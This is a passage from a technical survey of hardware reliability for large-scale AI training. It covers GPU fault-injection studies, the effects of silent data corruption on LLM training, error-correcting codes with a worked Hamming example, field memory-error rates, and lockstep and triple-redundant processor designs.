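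In *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (2021), Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues compared software fault injection with neutron beam tests. Their 1,224 hours of beam time exposed GPUs to as many neutrons as 13 million years at ground level, and the injections took 350 GPU-hours. To predict each program's rate of silent errors, they measured how often neutrons upset each type of arithmetic unit and multiplied that rate by the share of injected errors that reached the program's output. For most programs, the prediction was within a factor of five of the measured rate. For crashes and other detected errors, the predictions were too low by orders of magnitude, because most of these errors began in schedulers and other control circuits that the injectors couldn't reach.

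ByteDance's defective GPUs failed more often in longer number formats, and its engineers guess that this is because those formats use larger circuits. The beam results also support that guess. On the newer of the two GPU generations tested, every program had a higher error rate in higher precision, which Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues likewise attribute to larger circuits. However, a circuit that is a larger target for neutrons need not also contain more defects.

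Manufacturers can use more than one method. For example, slides by Saxena (2021) of Nvidia list both fault injection and neutron-beam campaigns for the company's driving computers.

### Three million hours inside a simulated GPU

The best evidence of what a defective GPU does to its results comes from Tung and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia. They injected stuck-at faults into a gate-level model of a data-centre GPU. The campaign took more than three million simulator-hours, or over 340 years on a single simulator.

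The workload was 63 micro-benchmarks, tiny programs that each perform addition, multiplication or matrix multiplication in one number format. Some ran on the ordinary arithmetic units and others on the tensor cores. For each program, Tung and colleagues first discarded fault sites that its inputs could never activate, which in one typical case cut the list from 6,925 sites to 1,507. Across all combinations of program and fault, they recorded about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and 28,000 hangs or detected errors.

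The silent cases contained some 600 million wrong values:

| Wrong value | Share of all wrong values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary-looking number | 48.31% |
| Plus infinity | 0.49% |
| NaN | 0.39% |
| Minus infinity | 0.13% |

Only 1.01% of the wrong values are NaN or infinity, because a floating-point number needs a 1 in every exponent bit to become either one, and most numbers are several bit flips away from that. Tung and colleagues conclude that checks for NaN and infinity may catch only a small subset of silent errors. However, each silent case contained 24,000 wrong values on average, and a single NaN among them would be enough for a check to detect the error. Such a check could therefore catch well over 1% of faulty runs.

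The zeros come mostly from faults in the control circuits, which schedule the work. The benchmarks filled the output memory with zeros beforehand, so if such a fault cancels a calculation, the zeros remain. In a real training job, that memory may still hold the results of an earlier calculation, so the same defect could leave old numbers there, which would be harder to spot than zeros.

Control faults did the most damage per fault and often corrupted 20% to 75% of a core's output. Faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted fewer values, but they still matter because these units take up most of the chip's area and so contain most of the possible faults.

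Wrong values that looked like ordinary numbers usually differed from the right ones in several bits. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of these errors, compared with 72% to 98% in studies of ordinary processors. The low-order bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the exponent circuits being simpler than those that handle the fraction.

The errors also appeared at regular intervals in memory. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and the threads in a group share circuits, so one bad circuit corrupts every result that passes through it. Tensor-core faults produced a pattern that repeated every 16 addresses, while faults in the ordinary arithmetic units produced one that repeated every 4 addresses in 32-bit arithmetic. An engineer might be able to use such a pattern to identify the faulty unit.

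The study left out slow paths, which cause many of the intermittent errors in real chips. Tung and colleagues argue that errors from a slow path travel along the same wires as those from a stuck one and leave similar patterns. This argument is reasonable for the shape of the errors, but it doesn't cover how often they occur. The model also had only two streaming multiprocessors, the cores of a GPU, while Nvidia's older Volta chips have 80. One faulty core could corrupt half the output, which couldn't happen on a full chip. The campaign also covered only one architecture, and the intervals between errors may differ on others.

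### What random bit flips get wrong

Many software injectors flip one random bit in one random number. In bfloat16, half of these flips land in the exponent. But Tung and colleagues found that exponent bits were the least likely to flip in their simulated GPU, and that most errors produced a zero or changed several bits at once. They recommend that software injectors use the measured frequencies to choose the type of error and then the bits to flip, and space the errors at the observed intervals.

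The difference matters because the effect on training depends on which bit flips. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix-multiplication instructions while training a language model with 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps on one GPU. Flips in the fraction and the sign had no noticeable effect on the final loss. Flips in the higher exponent bits raised the loss or produced NaN. Random single-bit injection therefore overstates the harm from ordinary bit errors, because it flips the higher exponent bits too often. But it doesn't cover faults that turn a whole block of results to zero, so it could overstate or understate the harm overall.

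### Training on machines known to be defective

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied servers with real faults instead of using a fault model. The researchers, from Harvard and Amazon, obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had rejected after stress tests revealed silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both. Their compiler made the training bitwise deterministic, so any difference between the two servers' results came from the hardware.

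They first tested the two main parts of each layer in a language model, attention and the feed-forward network. After each part finished its calculation, they compared the outputs and replaced the defective server's values with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 servers produced errors in this test. On the worst server, about one in 35 values in the forward attention outputs was wrong, while on others it was fewer than one in a hundred million. The errors came in bursts separated by long stretches without errors.

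On one server, the worst errors in the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes gradients, averaged trillions of times the size of the correct value. A relative error can be that large simply because the correct value is close to zero. On another server, the worst feed-forward errors in the forward pass were on average as large as the correct values, which would happen if the values had turned to zero or doubled.

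The second test measured the error in a whole training step. The team let the errors spread through the step, compared the resulting gradients, and then copied the healthy server's parameters to the defective one. With *g* as the correct gradient and *g*′ as the defective server's, they calculated

worst-case noise = max over all steps of ‖*g*′ − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of the gradient when all its components form one long vector. The highest figure for any server was 5.1%. Even frequent errors, then, barely changed the direction of a single step.

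In the third test, the team stopped correcting errors and trained a model the size of Llama 3 8B for 2,500 steps. Every defective server's loss matched the healthy server's, but its parameters drifted steadily away from the healthy server's. One server showed no drift until step 450. Most servers drifted at about the same rate, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error nudges training onto a different path, and that training itself then drives the two models apart.

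A different path is not necessarily a worse one. The team also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows how five of the servers did on one set, CosmosQA:

| Server | Wrong values in forward attention | Worst-case gradient noise | CosmosQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | none | 90.8% |
| 3 | none seen | almost none | 90.8% |
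| 6 | 1 in 580 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| 9 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.7% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% | 90.6% |

Server 11 made the most errors but still trained a good model. Server 6 rarely made errors in the first test, but its loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning and the finished model got every question wrong. Loss spikes on other servers came earlier, which left time for training to recover. Apart from server 6, no defective server's model disagreed with the healthy server's model on more than 6.2% of the CosmosQA answers. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy server changed 6.7% of the answers, so for most of these servers the corruption did no more harm than an arbitrary choice of data order.

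Checking the servers could change how often they made errors. Server 14 rarely made an error while the team compared every attention and feed-forward output, but it had wrong gradients at every step when the team checked only once per step. Stopping to compare results lowers the load on the chips, and some defects appear only under heavy load. The error frequencies in the table are therefore probably too low. The sample also excludes defects that the stress tests missed, which are the ones an operator is most likely to have in a live cluster.

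### When training is most fragile

Three of the four researchers later studied what makes training vulnerable, using 12 defective servers and a smaller model. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, and *β*<sub>2</sub>, which controls how slowly the training algorithm discounts the size of past gradients. Raising either makes training less stable even on healthy hardware.

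| Learning rate | *β*<sub>2</sub> | Worst final loss compared with healthy server | Servers more than 0.5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | +0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | +0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | training diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | +0.27% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | +3.08% | 6 |

Training at the highest learning rate gave the best result on the healthy server but was the least tolerant of faulty hardware, so a team that tunes its settings on healthy hardware might well choose that rate.

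Corruption was most dangerous early in training. When training began from a healthy checkpoint saved at step 2,000, the worst final loss rose by only 0.05% at the same high learning rate. But with other settings and a checkpoint from step 3,000, five servers still ended more than 0.5% worse, even though training on the healthy server was stable throughout.

Errors also depended on model size. One server made no errors with the standard model and trained a wider model normally, but produced NaNs with an even wider one. Skipping every step that contained a NaN did not fix the run, because the gradients were already exploding. The researchers also tried capping each gradient value relative to its recent size. With high learning rates, this prevented divergence and reduced the number of servers with clearly worse results from five to one, but it slightly worsened the result on healthy hardware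 and did not prevent the NaNs.

### Replaying simulated defects in 7,664 training runs

Fifteen servers are too few to separate the effects of fault rate, location and number format. LLM-PRISM, by Tyagi and colleagues, combined hardware simulation with software injection to run many more trials. It injected stuck-at faults into the design of Nvidia's H100 GPU and collected over 6,000 error signatures, each a record of which bits and values went wrong. It kept only the signatures that got past the chip's protections and replayed them in software during training. The defect had a fixed probability of occurring at each step.

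They trained two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, 7,664 times in all on 16 GPUs, one of which behaved as if defective. They judged each finished model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The healthy baseline was 28.54, and since healthy runs vary by up to 1%, only larger changes counted. For the smaller model, with 124 million parameters, the outcomes were:

| Number format | Unchanged | Perplexity changed by over 1% | Crashed |
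|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP16, the other common 16-bit format, has five exponent bits to bfloat16's eight, and FP8 has only eight bits in total. With FP8, training almost always either crashed or was unharmed by the fault. An operator may prefer that to FP16, with which training survived more often but more of the surviving models were silently damaged. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the crashes to the narrow range of numbers that short formats can represent. That explanation fits FP8 but not bfloat16, which crashed more often than FP16 despite having a much wider range.

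The error rate made the largest difference. Defects that caused errors in 1% of steps or fewer left perplexity at the baseline, while those that caused errors in 5% or more raised it. With an error in every step, the median FP16 model still had a perplexity of 28.58, but the worst 5% had perplexities of 192 or more. Altenbernd and colleagues also found that the damage depended on the error rate. Flips in every step raised their final loss from 4.30 to 7.38, flips in one step in ten raised it to 4.77, and flips in one step in a thousand had no measurable effect.

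The two teams disagree about which calculations are most sensitive. Altenbernd and colleagues saw lasting damage almost only from faults in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass were among the most harmful, along with faults in the gradients that pass from one layer to the next. Faults in the weight gradients did little harm, partly because averaging across 16 GPUs diluted them. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which team is right. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits inside one small section of one GPU for 1,000 steps, while Tyagi and colleagues corrupted larger blocks of results and trained to the end.

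Tyagi and colleagues tested the larger model on questions about children's books and on sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Models that had recovered from loss spikes, or had drifted without any visible sign, scored below the healthy baseline on both tests even though their perplexity was near normal. Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned models were less affected, but fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on healthy hardware.

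### Where injected and real faults agree

Injected and real faults have much the same effect on training. Most runs survive, the parameters drift while the loss looks normal, and a few runs fail badly. Both kinds of fault do more damage early in training. LLM-PRISM's larger model was somewhat more prone to hidden damage than its smaller one, with 13.8% of FP16 runs changed compared with 11.0%. In the Amazon experiments, only the widest model produced NaN.

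The simulated faults and the real faulty servers agree much less on timing. In LLM-PRISM, each step has the same chance of an error, whatever happened in the step before. Ma and colleagues' servers erred in bursts, or ran for 450 steps before the first error, and two of them were at their worst just after start-up. A burst gives training less time to recover than the same number of errors spread evenly, so a simulation with the right average error rate may still underestimate the damage.

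The location of the errors is uncertain too. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults only into bfloat16 matrix multiplications, yet none of ByteDance's defective GPUs that failed at matrix multiplication did so in that format. LLM-PRISM covers more of the chip but gives extra weight to single-bit flips. Tung and colleagues, several of whom also worked on LLM-PRISM, found that these flips were in the minority.

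The crash rates are the least transferable results. LLM-PRISM's 17% to 42% come from a deliberate mix of fault rates, including defects that cause a fault at every step. None of the 15 real servers crashed in the Amazon and Harvard pre-training runs, though those runs were much shorter than a full training run. An operator can use LLM-PRISM to compare number formats, but its percentages don't measure the chance that a defective GPU will ruin a job.

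Real defective hardware avoids these problems, but it is hard to keep. Ma and colleagues had their servers only until technicians repaired them and returned them to service, so nobody can repeat the experiment on the same defects, whereas anyone can rerun an injection campaign. A sensible compromise is to develop protections with injected faults and then test them on a few chips known to be defective, which an operator would have to set aside instead of sending for repair.

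## Protecting memory and links with error-correcting codes

Random bit flips describe many memory errors fairly well, though they are a poor model of a broken arithmetic unit. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate results of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy dropped noticeably at one flip per ten billion bits, or about 13 flips across all its weights, and fell to the level of guessing at one per billion.

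Engineers have had a good defence against such flips since 1950, when Richard Hamming of Bell Labs published the code that bears his name.

### A Hamming code by hand

To encode the four data bits 1011, the code adds three check bits to make a seven-bit word. The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data bits fill positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit belongs to a group of positions, and the encoder sets it so that the group contains an even number of 1s.

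| Check bit | Positions in its group | Data bits in the group | Value of the check bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

The memory stores 0110011. Suppose bit 6 flips and the word becomes 0110001. The decoder counts the 1s in each group again. The count is still even in group 1, but it is now odd in groups 2 and 4. Adding the numbers of the odd groups gives the syndrome, 2 + 4 = 6, which is the position of the bad bit, so the decoder flips bit 6 back.

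This works because each position belongs to a different combination of groups. With *r* check bits there are 2<sup>*r*</sup> possible syndromes. One of them means "no error", and every position in the word needs one of its own, so protecting *m* data bits requires

2<sup>*r*</sup> ≥ *m* + *r* + 1

Four data bits need three check bits, but 64 data bits need only seven. Longer words are therefore much cheaper to protect.

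### Two flips and three

If bits 3 and 6 both flip, the syndrome is 5, and the decoder flips bit 5, which was correct. To prevent this, designers add one more check bit that makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. The result is a single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting (SEC-DED) code.

| Number of 1s in the word | Syndrome | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Accepts the word |
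| Odd | Any | Assumes one flip and corrects it |
| Even | Not 0 | Reports an uncorrectable error |

Three flips also make the count odd, so the decoder treats them as a single flip. Suppose bits 1, 3 and 5 of the stored word flip, giving 1100111. All three groups are now odd and the syndrome is 7, so the decoder flips bit 7, which was correct. The word becomes 1100110, and its data bits are 0110 instead of 1011. The program receives the wrong data, while the error counter records one successful correction.

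The decoder for this small code miscorrects every triple flip. Longer codes have some syndromes that match no position, so a decoder that gets one of these can detect an error. The decoder for a code with 64 data bits and eight check bits miscorrects a little over half of random triple flips and reports the rest. These odds hold only for random errors, because attackers who flip memory bits deliberately can aim for patterns that the code misses.

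### Chipkill and stacked memory

Accidental bit flips aren't always independent, since a whole memory chip can fail at once. IBM introduced chipkill in the 1990s to protect against this. In its simplest form, it spreads a 72-bit word over 72 chips, one bit on each. If a chip dies, each word loses only one bit, which SEC-DED can correct.

Other codes treat a group of neighbouring bits as one symbol. A Reed–Solomon code with 2*t* check symbols can correct *t* wrong symbols, however many bits are wrong in each. This suits memory faults, which often damage several bits that share a wire or a circuit.

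Chipkill is poorly suited to accelerators because a GPU fetches each block of data from a single memory device, leaving no other chips to spread the block across. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* calls correction of a whole failed device "expensive and impractical" for this reason. According to *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025), the HBM3 generation of high-bandwidth memory always moves data in 32-byte packets. Ko and colleagues give the space for check bits as two bytes per packet.

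SEC-DED needs only ten of those 16 bits to protect 32 bytes. But Ko and colleagues describe a driver circuit in HBM3 that serves 32 bits of a packet and can corrupt all of them when it fails. Correcting an arbitrary 32-bit symbol takes 64 check bits, four times the space available. HBM3 chips also have their own code, which can correct a 16-bit symbol before the data leaves the memory. It can't correct the errors from a failed driver, and it doesn't cover the connections between the stacked layers.

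Ko and colleagues propose RangeGuard, which sorts numbers into ranges and uses the 16 bits to protect only a four-bit label for each number's range. If an error moves a number into another range, the memory controller recovers the right label and substitutes a typical value from the correct range. This can repair two 32-bit numbers per packet even if every bit in them is wrong. A Llama model with one billion parameters kept its accuracy when injected errors flipped one bit in a million.

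By design, the scheme ignores flips that leave a number in its range, and its repairs are approximate. That may be an acceptable trade-off for answering queries. In training, it would undermine bitwise determinism. Two runs could differ because of an ordinary memory error, so a difference between them would no longer indicate a defective processor.

### Containing and repairing memory faults

When correction fails, Nvidia's A100 and H100 GPUs can still limit the damage in three steps (Nvidia, 2023). The first is error containment, in which the GPU stops the bad data from spreading and terminates the program that was using it, while other programs on the same GPU carry on. The driver then marks the affected page of memory as unusable, which Nvidia calls page offlining. At the next reset, the hardware permanently replaces the bad row of memory cells with a spare, and the page becomes available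 again.

Each bank of GPU memory has eight spare rows to replace rows with uncorrectable errors, and a GPU can remap up to 512 rows in all. Remapping fails if the bank has no spares left, if an already remapped row goes bad again, or if the GPU has already remapped 512 rows. If Nvidia's diagnostic tool confirms the failure, the GPU qualifies for replacement.

Some newer chips can replace larger parts of their memory. Nvidia's *RAS Repair* explains that some Blackwell GPUs have spare memory channels. After two remappings in one bank, the next uncorrectable error there triggers an attempt to replace the whole channel with a spare. Linux now also supports row retirement on AMD's MI300 accelerators.

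Protection varies across the processor's on-chip memory. Some structures use SEC-DED, but others have only a parity bit, which detects a single flip but can't repair it. Nvidia expects background radiation to cause a few such errors in healthy chips, so a GPU qualifies for replacement only after more than four, a threshold that roughly separates radiation-induced errors from hardware defects.

Containment matters most when several customers share a GPU. It does little for a training job on thousands of GPUs, because the job can't continue after a GPU terminates one of its programs. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes a double-bit error on an H100 that ended a job after almost 23 hours. The job failed 11 seconds after the error, and the server took no new work for another 19 hours.

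### Memory errors in the field

Cui and colleagues studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 448 A100 and 608 H100 GPUs. Over 11.7 million GPU-hours, they counted 34 uncorrectable memory errors on the A100s and 24 on the H100s. The average time between errors was 283,271 GPU-hours for the A100s and 88,768 for the H100s.

Most of that difference comes from capacity, since each H100 has 96 GB of memory and each A100 has 40 GB. Per gigabyte, the time between errors was 25% shorter on the H100, but there were so few errors that this could easily be chance.

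H100s remained usable after 92% of the errors, thanks to recovery, though jobs that hit an error still nearly always failed. Eight of the 24 row remappings on H100s failed. Cui and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of spare rows, noting that the limit stayed at 512 rows per GPU when memory capacity grew. But 24 errors across 608 GPUs are very unlikely to have used up 512 rows on any one GPU. More likely, errors recurred in the same bank or row, which would suggest a persistent defect.

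Rates were somewhat lower in two larger fleets. Ko and colleagues cite 72 interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors during Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that high-bandwidth memory was the leading cause of interruptions in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, accounting for 155 (22.9%). Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports two uncorrectable memory errors among 17 failures on 504 Blackwell-generation B200 GPUs over 55 days.

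| GPUs | What the operators counted | Per billion GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | Uncorrectable errors | 3,500 |
| Delta, H100 | Uncorrectable errors | 11,300 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Job interruptions | 3,400 |
| Meta, later job | Job interruptions | 2,700 |
| Lablup, B200 | Recorded failures | 3,000 |

The fourth figure assumes eight GPUs per server. The last is based on two events, so the true rate could be anywhere from a few hundred to over 10,000. Even so, all five rates are well above ByteDance's 514 silent corruption incidents per billion hours. Without the codes, many of these memory errors would also have been silent.

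Memory errors, like silent corruption, are unevenly distributed, so an average rate can mislead. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 10,693 GPUs in three supercomputers, including Delta. The rate of double-bit errors was more than 2,500 times as high on one machine as on another. On Delta, 65% of the single-bit errors in a 388-day period occurred on one day. About 4.7% of GPUs had single-bit errors, and fewer than 0.53% had a double-bit error.

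Delta provides little evidence that corrected errors are a useful warning of more serious ones. Only two of its GPUs had double-bit errors in that period. One had no single-bit errors all year, and the other had its first two only when the double-bit error occurred.

Detection makes a large practical difference. At Meta, automation handled many hardware failures well, but another 37 interruptions came from silent corruption or numerical problems such as NaNs. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and each investigation took from several hours to several days.

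### Checksums on links

Data also needs protection while it moves between chips. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, uses a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats a packet as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor using arithmetic without carries, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division. If the remainders differ, the sender transmits again, starting from the last packet known to be good.

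Links can rely on detection alone because the sender still has the data and can resend it. An *r*-bit checksum misses a randomly garbled packet about once in 2<sup>*r*</sup> times, or once in 4.3 billion for 32 bits. Memory often holds the only copy of its data, so its code must also correct errors.

Some jobs fail despite retransmission. Cui and colleagues counted 1,922 NVLink errors on Delta's A100s and none on the H100s. A job that encountered an error had a 54% chance of failing. Five of the 17 failures in Lablup's cluster were also NVLink errors. The hardware reported all of these errors, however. In 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, Lei and colleagues saw no silent corruption from communication, which they attribute to the layers of checks on the links.

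### Valid codes for wrong numbers

A processor can't compute directly on protected words, because the product of two valid codewords is usually not a valid codeword. Instead, it removes the check bits, does the calculation, and computes new check bits for the result. Suppose the correct answer is 1011 but a defective multiplier returns 0110. The encoder stores 1100110, which is a valid codeword, so the decoder will accept it. If the GPU sends the number to another chip, the link's checksum will also be correct.

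ECC error counts give little information about whether a GPU's arithmetic is correct. Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between these counts and silent corruption on ByteDance's defective GPUs. A GPU with no recorded memory errors may still multiply incorrectly, and corrected memory errors are not evidence of faulty arithmetic.

Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as a source of their incidents, but Lei and colleagues examined eight machines that had corrupted data and traced the fault in one to high-bandwidth memory. The other seven had faults in the circuits that execute calculations. In the machine with the memory fault, a GPU saved a 32-bit intermediate value during the forward pass, and one bit had flipped when the GPU read the value again in the backward pass. ECC did not report the flip, but a check that compares repeated calculations caught it.

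A working SEC-DED decoder corrects any single flip in a stored word. Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC mechanism itself failed, and a defective encoder or decoder would explain the uncorrected flip they saw. The bit may instead have flipped before the GPU added the check bits or after it removed them, in which case the memory cells may have been sound. A miscorrected triple flip is less likely, because it would normally have registered as a corrected error and damaged other bits nearby.

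The two papers are easy to reconcile if such cases are rare, since Zheng and colleagues studied only 23 GPUs. An engineer looking for silent corruption should suspect the arithmetic first, but a test that checks only arithmetic would probably have passed the eighth machine.

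## How lockstep processors detect a fault

Memory codes can't check arithmetic, so the makers of brake controllers and similar equipment put a second processor core on the chip and have it repeat everything the first one does. Arm's *Cortex-M33 Dual Core Lockstep* (2017), a guide for chip designers, explains that two identical cores should always produce the same outputs if they start in the same state and receive the same inputs.

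### A second core two cycles behind

The main core runs the software and drives the connected hardware. The second core receives the same inputs, but its outputs go only to a comparator. The pair looks like one ordinary processor to the programmer and runs no faster than one.

Both cores must start in the same state. Designers often save power and space by leaving some registers, the core's small internal stores, without a reset circuit, so these registers hold arbitrary values at power-on. In a lockstep pair, differences between these values could reach the outputs and raise an alarm even though both cores are healthy. Arm's core therefore has an option that resets every register.

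The second core also runs slightly late. Texas Instruments (2020) describes a chip with two Arm Cortex-R5F cores that copies every input to the main core, holds the copy for two clock cycles and then feeds it to the second core. The chip delays the main core's outputs by two cycles as well, so that the comparator receives both results for the same instruction together. If every instruction took one cycle, the sequence would be:

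| Clock cycle | Main core runs | Second core runs | Comparator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction 1 | – | – |
| 2 | Instruction 2 | – | – |
| 3 | Instruction 3 | Instruction 1 | Instruction 1 |
| 4 | Instruction 4 | Instruction 2 | Instruction 2 |
| 5 | Instruction 5 | Instruction 3 | Instruction 3 |

Suppose the supply voltage dips in cycle 4 and disrupts both cores. Because the second core runs two cycles behind, the dip corrupts instruction 4 in the main core but instruction 2 in the second. The main core has already finished instruction 2 correctly, so the two results for that instruction differ and the comparator reports a fault. Without the delay, both cores would be running instruction 4 and might produce the same wrong result, which the comparator would accept.

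Placing the cores apart on the chip makes it unlikely that a hot spot or a particle strike will reach the same circuit in both. Arm also suggests building the second core differently, for example with another type of arithmetic unit or another layout, so that one electrical pulse is less likely to cause the same error in both.

### Reacting to a mismatch

In these designs the comparator doesn't hold back the main core's outputs. A wrong value may already be on its way to a motor when the comparator signals a mismatch, so the system must react before the value causes harm.

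According to Arm, lockstep detects a fault in a few cycles, while two separate processor chips take hundreds or thousands. At 300 MHz, ten cycles last 33 nanoseconds and a thousand last about 3 microseconds. If a controller updates the brake pressure every 5 milliseconds, even a thousand cycles take less than a thousandth of that interval. For such a controller, faster detection probably matters less than the other advantage Arm mentions, which is that developers no longer have to write checking code for two chips.

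Chips respond to a mismatch in different ways. On the chip that Microchip's *Dual Core Lockstep* describes, a mismatch triggers a reset directly. The Texas Instruments chip raises an interrupt, which leaves the response to the designer of the larger system. A reset clears a transient fault, but a persistent defect can cause another mismatch soon after the restart, and the controller may then have to switch itself off. That is acceptable for anti-lock braking, because the driver still has ordinary hydraulic brakes, but not for a flight computer that the aircraft needs to stay in the air.

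### Faults that lockstep misses

A common-cause fault affects both copies at once. The delay and the separation make such a fault less likely to produce two identical errors, but they don't help against a mistake in the design. Both cores have the same faulty circuit, use it in the same state two cycles apart, and get the same wrong answer. For one core with lockstep support, Arm lists a known design error in which instructions that move several registers to or from memory "may corrupt data under certain conditions". Lockstep also misses software bugs, because both cores run the same code.

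Lockstep also doesn't detect wrong inputs. If a sensor reports 40 km/h when the car is doing 80, both cores will calculate the brake pressure for 40. The same goes for data from memory, which the two cores usually share. Antmicro's *Dual core lockstep in VeeR EL2* (2026) describes lockstep for an open-source core. Only the main core can read and write the memories, and the second core receives delayed copies of what the main core read. A flipped bit in memory therefore reaches both cores, so a lockstep chip still needs error-correcting memory.

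A third gap is that the comparator can detect an error late, because it checks the outputs and a wrong value can sit in a register for a long time before the program uses it. Antmicro's design can also compare some of the registers directly, which would reveal such an error sooner.

Finally, the comparator can also fail unnoticed. Arm recommends building two comparators and treating an alarm from either as a failure. Texas Instruments (2023) uses the second comparator to keep checking for faults while the first runs a self-test. Microchip's software can inject an error into the comparator to check that a reset follows.

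### Two copies detect, three correct

When two copies disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. With three copies and a single fault, two still agree, and a voter can pass on their answer and identify the third as faulty.

Let *R* be the probability that one copy works throughout a given period, and assume that copies fail independently. All three work with probability *R*<sup>3</sup>. A particular pair works while the third copy fails with probability *R*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *R*), and there are three such pairs. If the voter is perfect, the triple gives the right answer with probability

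*R*<sup>3</sup> + 3*R*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *R*) = 3*R*<sup>2</sup> − 2*R*<sup>3</sup>

Subtracting *R* gives the benefit over a single copy, which factorises into *R*(1 − *R*)(2*R* − 1). This is positive only if *R* is above one half. Suppose a processor fails on average once in 10,000 hours, at a constant rate, and nobody repairs it during the period:

| | 10-hour flight | 10,000-hour mission |
|---|---|---|
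| One processor works throughout | 99.9% | 36.8% |
| At least two of three work throughout | 99.9997% | 30.6% |

Voting among three processors cuts the chance of failure on the flight from one in a thousand to three in a million. It makes failure more likely on the long mission, because any of the three processors can break and two must survive.

The three-in-a-million figure depends heavily on the processors failing independently. If 1% of processor failures struck all three copies at once, those failures alone would cause the system to fail on one flight in 100,000, more than three times the risk from independent failures. A voter that failed equally often would add the same risk. Once voting has dealt with independent faults, engineers reduce risk more by removing shared causes of failure than by adding copies.

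Repair also changes the result for long missions. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* (1978) describes SIFT, a flight computer built from off-the-shelf minicomputers. Several minicomputers run each task, and software votes on the results of every iteration before using them. With three copies of each task, SIFT survives any single failure of a processor or a data connection. The software then reassigns the work to healthy processors so the computer can survive another failure. The processors need only be loosely synchronized because the software compares their results once per iteration.

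### IBM's duplicated execution units

Slegel and Averill (1999) recall that before IBM adopted duplication in its mainframes, it spread checking circuits throughout the processor, such as parity checks and small pieces of duplicated control logic. As a rule of thumb, 20% to 30% of all logic went to detecting and recovering from errors. These checkers often lay on the slowest signal paths and so limited the clock speed. They also complicated the design and were a particularly poor fit for hand-optimised arithmetic circuits.

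IBM changed its approach with the G4 processor in 1997 and kept the new design for the G5 in 1998. Both processors contain two complete copies of the unit that fetches and decodes instructions and of the unit that executes them, and they compare the copies' signals on every clock cycle. Spainhower and Gregg (1998), in *G4*, call the G4 the first of IBM's mainframes built in CMOS (the technology used in nearly all modern chips) to equal or surpass the fault tolerance of the older bipolar machines.

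The comparison is only half of the scheme. A separate recovery unit keeps a copy of the processor's entire state, protected by an error-correcting code, and accepts a new result only after the two execution units have agreed on it. When they disagree, the G5 goes through these steps in hardware:

1. It freezes the saved state, so that no unchecked result can enter it.
2. It finishes writing to memory the results of instructions that had already passed the check.
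3. It resets the working circuits and restores the registers from the saved state.
4. It starts again from the instruction after the last one that passed.

The whole sequence takes several thousand cycles, or roughly ten microseconds at 500 MHz, and is invisible to the running program. If another error occurs before the processor completes a single instruction, the processor stops permanently. The machine then moves the saved state to a spare processor, which resumes from the same point.

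Retry therefore handles transient faults, and sparing handles permanent ones. A processor with an intermittent defect may pass the retry and stay in service, but on a G5 this does little harm because the comparison catches every error the defect causes before the error spreads.

Duplication also took fewer transistors than one might expect. Of the G5's 25 million transistors, 13 million are in its main cache and 5 million in other memory arrays, which leaves 7 million for logic. The second copies make up at most half of that logic, or 14% of the chip's transistors. IBM protected the cache with parity, since the next level of cache or the main memory always held another copy of its data.

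IBM later returned to distributed checkers. *IBM z6* (Webb, 2007) describes a four-core processor with more than 20,000 error checkers and a clock above 4 GHz, up from 1.7 GHz in its predecessor. The processor keeps retry and spare cores, but Webb's list of protections does not include duplicated execution units. Many of the checkers use parity or residues. A residue check repeats a calculation on remainders. For example, 7 and 8 leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 3, so their product must leave 2. If a circuit returns 57, which leaves 0, the check detects the error. It misses 59, which also leaves 2, but it catches any single flipped bit in the result, because a flip changes the number by a power of two and no power of two is divisible by 3.

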